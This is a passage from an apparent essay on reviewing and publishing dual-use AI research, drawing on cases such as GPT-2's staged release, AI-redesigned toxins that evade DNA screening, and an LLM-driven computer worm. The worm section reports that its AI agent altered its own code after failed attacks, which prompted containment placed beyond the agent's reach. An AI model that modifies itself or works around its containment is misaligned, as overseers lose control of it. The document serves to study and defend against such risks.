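Each stage supplies a different part of the formula. Plausibility tests show whether there could be any extra attacks, and performance tests give evidence about the two shares. Only observed use reveals much about the number of attackers and how often they act. A team has no observed use to study before it publishes, so a reviewer can't check these last two numbers in time, and they are the ones experts find hardest to agree on.

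A team can look at how people misused earlier systems, but future misuse may differ. Goldstein and Sastry recount that US government analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was that criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Goldstein and Sastry's framework can only assess misuses that somebody has thought of.

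### The cost of reduced openness

The formula counts only attacks, so it understates the downsides of withholding. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, argue that restricting publication has its own risks, because fewer people can take part in research and a few wealthy groups and nations may gain disproportionate control over AI. In the worked example, withholding the method results in 3 fewer attacks but also means that only one laboratory has it.

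Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about publication to beliefs about how serious each kind of risk is, whether restriction works, and whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon. Someone who thinks another group will release the technology anyway sees little point in holding it back. People who expect more dangerous systems soon may want to practise restraint now, even if it isn't necessary for today's systems.

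They did not try to measure the harms of reduced openness, but called for researchers to investigate those harms more thoroughly by talking to the communities affected and studying fields that already restrict publication. They also thought a legitimate process for deciding what to publish could remove much of the danger, because a laboratory could then no longer cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

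Few researchers always release everything needed to run their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons, as Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out in 2019. This is still true. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to check what accompanied 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. About a third came with code, data and trained models, 44% lacked the trained models, and 13% lacked the code. Withholding a model for safety therefore departs less from normal practice than the argument about openness suggests, though it still matters who loses access and what they would have done with it.

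### How capable AI changes the inputs

Withholding a result protects people only until somebody else finds it. In computer security, a person who finds a flaw commonly gives the software maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, which makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it during that time. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others find only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. They contrast this with a case from October 2026, in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

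Maintainers of other projects report the same change. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes duplicate reports reaching curl, a very widely used data transfer program, because several people run the same AI tools on it. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda, who formerly led the Go programming language's security team, argues that confidentiality matters much less than it did because attackers can ask their own language model.

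The experiments are less one-sided. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from the security company AISLE, tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, but the researchers told the models which files to examine and included only flaws that the company's own AI system had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models similar help on six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the company Echo in which three leading models searched the same three open-source projects. They produced 121 distinct potential issues, of which one was found by all three models and 100 were each found by just one.

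It seems that one person with one model is unlikely to find a particular secret, but the odds are much better when many people search with different models, or when someone tells them where to look. Even a very small hint can be enough. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. This weakens the case for publishing a finding while withholding its method. In the worked example, partial publication was assumed to cause only one extra attack, but that number rises if an AI agent can reconstruct the method from the finding.

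Withholding code still makes AI research harder for AI agents to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce a central result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers. The highest success rate was 41% on papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% on those without trained models, and 15%, from a different agent, on those without code. The agents were not the strongest available and had one attempt each, so these figures probably understate what a determined group could do. Training can also improve agents' ability to reproduce research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to direct a coding agent and work out details that papers leave unstated. On new tasks, it scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5.

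Rediscovery will probably speed up less in fields that rely on physical experiments. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect hypotheses to become almost free to generate while laboratory work stays expensive, so fields whose results a computer can check would advance faster. A withheld algorithm may therefore be rediscovered sooner than a withheld laboratory technique.

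AI also lets more people use published results, such as the novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested on biology problems at a computer. In software security, Lbath and colleagues counted the people whom public records credit with finding flaws. People with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in the first ten months of 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after several years of decline. The records rarely list the tools used, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

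It is less clear whether this has led to more attacks. In demonstrations, AI models have turned published patches into working attacks within hours. Yet among flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time before a US government catalogue listed the attack was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Defenders may have handled more flaws, and more severe ones, without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that such catalogues capture. Lbath and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, there is strong evidence on performance but little on observed use.

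In the worked example, if AI raises the share able to use the result from 10% to 40%, the extra attacks rise from 10 to 40, and the fix has to stop 20% of the expected attacks for publication to break even. If easier rediscovery also reduces the share who lacked the knowledge from 20% to 5%, the extra attacks fall back to 10. But defenders can rediscover the result too, so less of their protection depends on the paper. Easier rediscovery therefore makes publication matter less for both sides, and a team mainly controls who learns of the result first and by how many months.

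### Where the estimate fails

Counting attacks gives a stolen payment the same weight as a pandemic. Weighting each attack by its harm would correct this in principle, but the result would then depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a publication prevents 50 frauds but adds a small chance of an event that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths if that chance is one in ten thousand and a tenth of a death if it is one in ten million, and no test a reviewer could run would distinguish the two. In such cases, the worst plausible outcome is a better guide than the average.

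Several papers can each pass review because they add little to what attackers can already do, yet cause serious harm together. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that even minor improvements without scientific novelty become alarming if they make attacks cheaper. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging the whole family of methods a paper belongs to. They exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, for the same reason they exclude the argument that someone else will publish. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics objected that its text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation, but later models soon began to remove that obstacle.

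This advice conflicts with Partnership on AI's suggestion that authors concentrate on what their own work adds. That is still the right thing to describe in a paper, because it is what authors know best. But publication decisions should also consider what the next few papers are likely to add, which may be hard for a single team to judge.

Unlike a decision to withhold a result, publication can't be reversed. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it uses one set of numbers for all time. If better AI raises the share of attackers able to use a result from 10% to 40% two years after publication, the team can't do anything about the 30 additional attacks. Waiting also carries a risk, since attackers may find the result while defenders are still unprepared. When the estimate is close to zero, a short delay with a fixed review date is usually safer than immediate publication,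 especially if defenders can have the result in the meantime.

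## Running the review from the start of a project

A team that first considers misuse when its paper is finished can do little more than cut or delay the paper. A year earlier, it could have studied a defence instead of an attack, kept dangerous data out of a model, chosen not to build the most harmful component, or decided who would see the results. Partnership on AI left research leaders to choose when in a project to hold reviews, and most projects offer six points at which to do so.

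| Stage | What reviewers receive | What they ask | Who takes part | What the team can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A paragraph or a conversation | Who might want this for a harmful purpose, and is there a safer version of the question? | The team, its leader and someone from another field | Everything, including whether to start |
| Funding | The proposal and a short statement of its risks | Has the team answered each serious risk with a decision in its plan? | A panel from several disciplines, and the funder | The question, the partners and the budget |
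| Design | The protocol, the data sources and a list of what the team will build | Can the study answer its question without the most dangerous part? | Specialists in the data and in security | Data, features, containment and access |
| Experiments | Interim results and reports of incidents | Is anything happening that the plan did not foresee? | The experimenters and the institution's security staff | Whether to continue, and under what controls |
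| Results | The findings, next to the earlier predictions | Is the result more dangerous than expected, and who needs to know? | The earlier reviewers, with new experts if necessary | Further experiments, access and private warnings |
| Writing | The draft, and any code, data or model for release | Which details do readers need? | People outside the team, and the journal or conference | Wording, omissions and timing |

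Few projects need all six reviews. A conversation at the idea stage is enough for most. The later reviews are for work that looks risky at that stage or turns out to be risky afterwards.

### Why ethics boards don't cover these harms

Many universities already have a board that reviews research before it starts. In the US, an Institutional Review Board (IRB) protects the people who take part in a study, and researchers can't collect data from them until the board approves the plan.

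US rules discourage these boards from considering what other people might later do with the results. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the health department's instruction that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". They add that many boards decline to review projects that study an algorithm and not people. They mention Microsoft's research division as an exception, since its review programme has considered effects on communities and societies as well as individuals.

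In an appendix, Partnership on AI gave further reasons against extending review boards to AI. Much AI research is privately funded, so it falls outside the US requirement for board review. Exemptions for second-hand data and quality assurance could cover much of the rest, because developers often train models on existing datasets and companies can describe a study as product testing. Countries also run their boards very differently, while an AI system from one country can do harm in others. Boards are complex and expensive, and extending them to AI would take new regulation and more staff. Partnership on AI preferred a lighter process that leaders could start at once, and accepted that it would be less rigorous and might miss some risks at first.

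### Choosing the question

The easiest change a team can make is to ask a different question. Suppose it plans to build a better voice cloner to find out how easily a caller could fool a bank. It could test the bank's checks with existing cloning tools instead. The bank would learn nearly as much, and the team wouldn't create a better cloner that others could misuse.

To prompt this kind of thinking, Partnership on AI suggested that leaders turn a seminar into an exercise in which some colleagues imagine all the ways the research could affect the world and others propose countermeasures. It also advised leaders to add a social scientist to the team if possible, and to seek the views of vulnerable groups that the technology might affect. If a serious concern comes up, the leader and the team look for a change of direction that avoids it, and in difficult cases they consult an ethics expert.

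It is harder to decide which ideas need more than a conversation. Partnership on AI thought the field might eventually sort research into risk levels, as biologists do with biosafety levels, and listed features that could put a project at a higher level:

- It makes some activity vastly more scalable.
- It involves vulnerable communities or protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious field.
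- It departs radically from the usual machine-learning designs.
- It enables the impersonation of people or of human abilities.
- People could apply it in ways that infringe human rights or civil liberties, or that weaken institutions.

Imitating a stranger's voice from three seconds of speech has at least the first and fifth features. Partnership on AI stressed that the list was incomplete and that these features call for more scrutiny, not a ban. A leader who used the list as a filter could still miss important cases, such as software for designing medicines, which doesn't obviously have any of the six features but later became a well-known example of dual-use AI.

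Predictions at this stage can be vague, especially for research that is far from any application. Partnership on AI acknowledged in a footnote that a new version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, has practically countless possible consequences, whereas a system that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has a much narrower range of uses. Even without an accurate forecast, reviewers can notice that a safer version of the question exists. They can also write down their assumptions, for example that a voice cloner will need an hour of recorded speech from its target. If the cloner later works with three seconds of speech, the team knows that the first review no longer applies.

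The idea stage is also the only point when researchers can abandon a project and lose almost nothing. At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that in some cases "we may not want to do the research", and that developers have to think about this long before they have anything to release.

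### Making funding depend on a review

Stanford University has run one of the best-documented early reviews, the Ethics and Society Review, since 2020. Researchers must complete it before they receive a grant from the university's institute for AI. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traced the idea to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a rejected grant. Satz had observed that institutional review boards (IRBs) consider risks to human subjects, not to human society. The review's founders attached it to funding because even AI researchers who never need IRB approval need funding. A voluntary checklist reaches only people who already care, and a conference can't impose its requirements until the study is over.

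Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Stanford added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

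The institute first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The panel has included anthropologists, historians, philosophers, computer scientists and medical researchers. Members score their concern from 1 to 5 and meet to discuss the proposals that worry them most. All applicants receive written comments, which are anonymous to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. Some applicants have to reply before the process can finish. The panel can recommend rejection as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

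In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small "seed" grants, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41. Applicants mentioned dual use in 10 of the 35 seed statements, and panel members raised it in eight. The study counted a panel member's point only if the applicants had not already made it, so these were presumably eight further projects. If so, applicants missed the issue in eight of the 18 projects where anyone raised it, which is a good reason to include people from outside the team.

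Raising a risk did not always change the research much. One team wanted to build a sensor that measures stress at work, and recognised that repressive governments or employers could use it for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to address this. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what they would do early on to reduce the risks of a company selling the technology. They promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design in every paper, and the panel accepted.

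Another team, developing models to analyse remote-sensing data for sustainability, argued that authoritarian states could already train such models for mass surveillance, so the project would add little to their capabilities. The panel objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was only assuming malicious actors would prefer other data. But it approved the project without requiring a response.

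Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. The review had influenced the design of their project, according to 58% of respondents and 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All the respondents were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who had passed the first time would do so only if they had to. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a concrete change they had made, which for one was a change to the project's main research question. Six others said it was too early to point to a change. One said that the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review before funding can come too late.

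These figures measure participation and opinion, not whether the review prevented any misuse. The study had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few of them had applied because of the review. Nobody followed up on the projects to find out whether the changes made the results harder to misuse.

In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%. This is good evidence that misuse is a common concern in AI research and that a university can keep such a review going for several years. But like the earlier figures, the submission doesn't identify any misuse that the review prevented.

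Reviews also take time, and Partnership on AI warned that researchers would resent a process that moved more slowly than their field. Stanford limited the burden by asking most applicants for about a page. None of the researchers interviewed wanted to write less, but nearly all said they would not have time for a heavier process. Several wanted more guidance because they found it hard to start from a blank page when looking for faults in their own plan. The panel's time is also limited. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that if staff or junior researchers sorted the proposals first, professors would have about half as many to read.

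A company team that doesn't apply for grants has no natural pause of this kind. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies attach the review to another resource, such as permission to hire. At Stanford, researchers can avoid the panel by finding money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this as a reason the review doesn't threaten academic freedom, but it also lets a team with a risky idea and another sponsor skip the review.

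Most funders ask for less. Their application forms tend to refer to public benefit and the needs of society, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme went further. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and independent experts then screened many of the proposals, with a deeper assessment for serious or complex cases, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. In biology, an agreement called the Bio Funders Compact has since 2024 encouraged governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity before they commit money. One of its advocates told the National Academies workshop that such reviews can catch risks before the research takes place, especially outside the United States.

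### Leaving out the dangerous parts

Once a project has a detailed plan, reviewers can ask whether the study needs each part of it. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it reaches, to find out whether such a threat was real. They left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide, unless these were strictly necessary to show that the threat was credible. They did not instruct it to remove traces of its activity and gave it no tools for doing so. Anyone who obtained the code would have to add these abilities.

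A stricter reviewer might have asked why the team had to build a worm at all. Guan and colleagues argue that society needs a scientific account of the threat to prepare for it, and that the benefits of the research outweigh its risks. This is a reasonable defence of a first demonstration, but it would be weaker for a second team that wanted to build a better worm, because the first team has already shown that the threat exists.

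Reviewers can also ask a team to leave out data, although this may make the result less useful. EvolutionaryScale develops AI models of proteins, which scientists use to study diseases and design drugs. According to the National Academies, it excluded millions of viral sequences from the training data of its model ESM-3. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would spread or survive. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale acknowledged that the exclusion reduced the model's scientific value for people who study viruses or develop vaccines, and said the company would reconsider whether to exclude such data from future models. A company that wants this protection has to decide before training, because it can't remove the data from a model that people have already downloaded.

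A team can more easily decide who gets access before it has produced material that could be stolen. Guan and colleagues restricted the worm's source code, settings and experimental data to the research team, under the university's oversight. A team that waits until it has results may find copies already on several laptops and a shared drive.

### Watching the experiments

Experiments may reveal a gap in a plan that looked safe. Guan and colleagues ran their worm only on a virtual network with no direct connection to the internet. Several times, after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed, the AI agent controlling the worm altered its own code. The team concluded that the agent might also be able to alter any protection inside the virtual machines, so they placed all the controls outside its reach. These controls blocked traffic out of the network, supplied stored copies of software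 in place of a live connection, closed the remaining routes out of the servers, and prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment. Automatic checks ran continuously to confirm that the controls were still in place.

The team also told university officials how sensitive the experiments were, partly so they could help defend the equipment against intruders. The team found that the university had no suitable procedures for this kind of research and that people had to design new ones. Guan and colleagues now recommend that independent reviewers assess the containment plan separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the system down. Such a review would be most useful before the first experiment, when the reviewers can still insist on changes.

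The people running the experiments are usually the first to see something unexpected, and they may have reasons to keep quiet. One reason, according to Partnership on AI, is the fear that a competitor will publish first while a review holds up the paper. A leader could promise in advance that any report will get a decision quickly, for example within a week, so that raising a concern doesn't mean an open-ended delay.

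### When the results are a surprise

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to design medicines, first considered misuse when the organisers of a Swiss security conference invited it to speak about how its technology could do harm. Its scientists had not considered it earlier because they worked mainly on computers and associated security with people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals. While preparing the talk, they tested whether their software could design toxic molecules and found that it could.

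By then the company had already built its software from data and programs that anyone could obtain, but it could still decide how far to take the demonstration. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, written shortly after the findings appeared in a journal in 2022, the company explains that it did not investigate whether most of the new molecules could be made, and did not make or test any. It stopped once the software had reproduced a known chemical weapon, since that was enough to prove the point. This was a sensible limit, but the scientists later observed that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them.

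According to Stanford HAI, the Stanford review revealed a similar danger much earlier, when a team applied for money to develop an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the instructions for their statement helped the researchers realise that somebody could use the algorithm to find toxic chemicals on purpose. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would appeal to malicious users and encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted government officials, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel of their own accord. As a result, Stanford began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI doesn't report what the team finally did, so the case shows that a simple prompt can reveal a risk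 early, but not that the safeguards worked.

An early review can also do harm if people treat it as final. Partnership on AI warned that researchers who believe they have covered every risk may be in more danger than those who know they haven't, particularly if they regard the review as a "one-shot" exercise. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in research on human subjects. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, they argue that ethics approval has become a box to tick for some researchers before they can start, and that boards should also look back at studies afterwards. *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow* recommends that teams discuss ethics throughout a project, not only at the beginning and end.

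Constant discussion would take a lot of time, so it makes sense to repeat the review mainly when something surprising happens. The team can return to the assumptions that reviewers wrote down at the idea stage if a system performs much better than expected, works with far less data or computing power, gains an ability that nobody planned, or attracts interest from unexpected users. A project that goes as planned needs no further meeting until the paper is ready. Stanford has also tried a fixed date. In the first year, its organisers were arranging for researchers to include a short update in their annual report to the funder, so that the panel could ask whether the project had changed.

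Both methods depend on somebody admitting that the project has changed. A team eager to publish may persuade itself that a striking result is roughly what it expected. Having someone outside the team compare the results with the original assumptions is safer, and takes little time if the assumptions are specific.

Before making their results public, Guan and colleagues also sought guidance from several university offices and told a number of Canadian government bodies about the threat. Because the project was still under way, these conversations influenced the containment of the worm and the plans for access to it as well as the paper. If the team had waited until publication, the officials could have commented only on results that were already public.

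### What is left when the paper is written

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took many months and several rounds of comments to publish its article. The scientists had left out some details themselves, and the journal and its reviewers asked them to remove many more. They found it difficult to disclose enough to keep the article from being vague. A team can also control the timing of publication at this stage, but the journal published the article early by mistake, and the scientists learned of it from blogs. Afterwards several people wrote to ask for the molecules, and the company refused.

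Guan and colleagues managed the risks from the start but still had to cut material from their paper. They removed parts of the method, details of the software and some experimental information, and for each cut they considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat. They had less to redact than they might have, because the worm had no tools for concealment.

The comparison is an unfair test of early review. Both accounts come from the teams themselves, and a computer worm's potential for misuse is obvious. An early review would have to show that it is useful in cases like that of the drug designers, who had a harmless purpose and no reason to expect trouble. The toxicity project at Stanford is therefore a better guide to what the company might have noticed if a funder had asked it about misuse at the start.

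Reviewers who see only the finished draft may also disagree about what to remove. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop about the long prepublication review of a report on weaknesses in DNA order screening. The reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had the most influence because authors may keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. EvolutionaryScale had an easier time with its own experts, whom it asked to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A team can agree on a standard like this at the design stage, before anyone has a paragraph to defend.

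Sharing withheld material also takes time to arrange. When Guan and colleagues released their paper in June 2026, they were still working with the university on a process for approved researchers to request the worm's code. Until that process exists, people who want to build defences have only the public version to work from. A team that expects to withhold something should start on these arrangements during the design stage, when it first decides who will have access.

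## Deciding which parts of a result to publish

A team can publish some parts of a research result without the others. The headline finding is the claim a newspaper would report. It rests on aggregate measurements, such as averages and success rates, and the method that produced them. Many AI papers also come with data, code and a trained model, whose weights are the numbers it learned during training. A paper may also discuss misuse and offer defences, such as a patch, a detector or advice to users.

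People need these parts for different purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether a danger is real usually needs only the finding and the measurements. A scientist who doubts the finding needs the method, and probably the data and code. Someone repairing a product needs to know exactly how it failed, which is also what an attacker most wants to know. Guan and colleagues published their findings about the computer worm but withheld its code. If they had made a single decision about the whole project, they would have had to either release the code or warn nobody.

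### The full record and the public statement

A team with a risky result should write two versions of its misuse discussion. The full version stays in the review file. It lists the misuses that reviewers considered, the evidence for each, their estimate of whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, what the team withheld and from whom, and a date for revisiting the decision. The public version explains what the work adds to existing capabilities, what kinds of material the team left out, and how to request them.

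For a study of voice checks at banks, the team's full record might include which product failed most often and why. The team could limit its public statement to two sentences, saying that some voice checks accept cloned voices and that it has told the makers and withheld the results for individual products.

The public statement can leave things out, but it must be true. A team that has identified a serious misuse shouldn't write that it foresees none. The team should also say that it has withheld material, because other scientists may otherwise waste months trying to repeat an experiment from an incomplete description. Bostrom's warning that visible secrecy attracts attention applies here, but a sentence naming the category of withheld material reveals much less than a blacked-out paragraph where the details would have been.

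Partnership on AI suggested that conferences and journals could let researchers submit the discussion of downstream consequences as supplementary material instead of including it in the paper. It also encouraged laboratories to describe their review process publicly and share what they learn. A laboratory can do this without disclosing the details of any review, for instance by reporting that it reviewed 40 papers last year and withheld code from three.

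The full record is itself dangerous because it may contain all five parts of a roadmap in plain language. It needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive material it describes. Reviewers have to follow the team's reasoning but rarely need working code, so the record can refer to the code without including it.

### The options, from least to most restrictive

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide a release decision into what a team releases, when, and to whom. The usual options combine these choices in different ways.

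| Option | Who gets what | Cost to reproducibility | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone gets everything | None | The team can't take it back |
| Redacted misuse discussion | Everyone gets the science, and reviewers also get the full discussion | Almost none | The science reveals the same danger |
| Withheld code or data | Everyone gets the findings and a description of the method | Others have to rebuild what is missing | Somebody rebuilds it, or a copy leaks |
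| Delay until a fix is in place | Defenders get the result first, and everyone else later | Outsiders can't check the result during the delay | No fix arrives, or attackers find the weakness first |
| Staged release | Everyone gets a weaker version, then stronger ones | Outsiders can test only the versions already released | Nobody watches for misuse between stages, or another group releases an equivalent |
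| Tiered access | Everyone gets a summary, and approved people get more | Checking the result depends on a gatekeeper | An approved user leaks the material, or the gatekeeper turns away people who need it |
| Private notice to defenders | Only people who can fix the problem get the result | Only the recipients can check it | The notice misses some defenders, or they ignore it |
| Withholding everything | Only the team has the result | Nobody else can check it | Others discover it while defenders are unprepared |

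Full publication suits most papers. Redacting the misuse discussion is the restriction that hinders other researchers least, because nobody needs that discussion to repeat an experiment, but it gives little protection if the danger lies in the technical sections.

Withholding code or data is harder on other researchers, because they have to rebuild what is missing. It also slows attackers, but the AI agents in Salunkhe and colleagues' tests sometimes managed without the code, so withholding code only delays them.

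Withholding a detail does not delay misuse if the material is already public. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, makes this point about the data used to train biological AI models. Trying to remove existing information about infectious diseases from the internet would probably be futile, and could harm the research and public health systems that rely on it. Yassif would instead manage access to the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to generate. A team should also check its earlier preprints, slides and public code repositories before deciding to withhold something, because a detail cut from the final paper may still be in a draft online.

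Few teams have their own system for controlling access to data, but a repository may be able to help. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data from all disciplines, told the National Academies workshop that Dryad's curators check every submission for sensitive material. If Dryad declines to publish a dataset, its staff refer the researchers to repositories with tighter controls.

Delaying publication until a fix is in place makes sense only if somebody is working on one. A team that promises to wait for a complete fix to a weakness nobody can patch, such as people's trust in a familiar voice, has in effect promised never to publish. It would do better to set a publication date and share it with defenders.

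Warning people privately is hard because a weakness may affect many organisations at once. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, discusses the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A weakness in one of these tools tends to appear in others, so a researcher who warns only one maker may leave the rest exposed. The three belong to a consortium, founded in 2024, that has drawn up data-sharing agreements for such cases, based on standard practice in computer security. It is now setting up a permanent working group to connect the tools' testers with their maintainers. Most of AI research has no equivalent, so a team that finds a weakness in voice checks, for example, has to compile its own list of people to warn.

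Withholding a whole project is hard to justify, since defenders get no warning and nobody can correct the team's mistakes. But it is often reasonable to withhold one part, such as the toxic molecules that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals refused to share.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over almost nine months. On 14 February 2019 it published a paper about the language model, samples of its writing, and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (learned weights). It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

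In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research groups at four institutions under a legal agreement. It also published a large collection of the model's output so that anyone could try to build a detector without having the model. Its staff watched public online forums for signs of misuse. According to the company's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), they found no direct evidence of misuse, only discussion of it by people who seemed to know little about machine learning.

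The tests of GPT-2 were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people already had.

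That is a sensible use of marginal capability, but it also shows a weakness of staged release. Each version becomes part of what people already have, so the next one looks like a small addition even if the total change from first to last is large. A team can guard against this by deciding before the first stage what evidence would stop later ones, and by comparing each version with what was available before the first release.

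Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the researcher Zachary Lipton, one of the prominent critics, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The charge of futility gained some support in August. Two days after OpenAI released its third version, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI could no longer keep a model of that size out of circulation, although it waited another ten weeks to release its own.

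Still, six months was long enough to build detectors and test how people responded to the text. It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any misuse. OpenAI found no misuse, but it could not see what people did with a model they had downloaded, and a government running a disinformation campaign would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum. Perhaps nobody had much use for the smaller versions. The monitoring could have revealed crude, widespread misuse, and it was useful to learn that there was none, but it could not rule out misuse by someone careful.

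### The protein-screening study of 2025

A study led by Microsoft combined private notice, delay and tiered access. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the scientist Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity when they found that openly available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software often failed to recognise it. They later extended the study to 72 toxins and viral proteins and, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), more than 75,000 redesigned variants. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

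Horvitz and Wittmann showed their first paper to a few trusted contacts. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it. They treated the weakness like a software flaw and kept it confidential while others prepared a patch. Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The wider team then worked confidentially for ten months to test and improve the defences. In about July 2024 it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. A preprint followed in December 2024, and the journal *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025. The updated software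 still missed a small fraction of the variants that seemed most likely to be dangerous.

Wittmann says the team wrote the original paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to publish. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and some urged restraint. The team submitted a manuscript that withheld sensitive details and explained why, and the peer reviewers asked for some of those details. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating the work.

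The team's answer was to give the sensitive material to a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the study, explained on the Microsoft Research podcast how the authors had sorted the material. For each item they asked what someone might do with it, and whether making it public would change the risk at all, given that the design tools were already open. This comparison allowed them to publish more than they had first intended, and the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that was missing from the preprint. They put what remained into three tiers of increasing sensitivity:

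1. The redesigned protein sequences, which would save someone the work of setting up the tools.
2. The same sequences with a record of whether the screening software had flagged each one.
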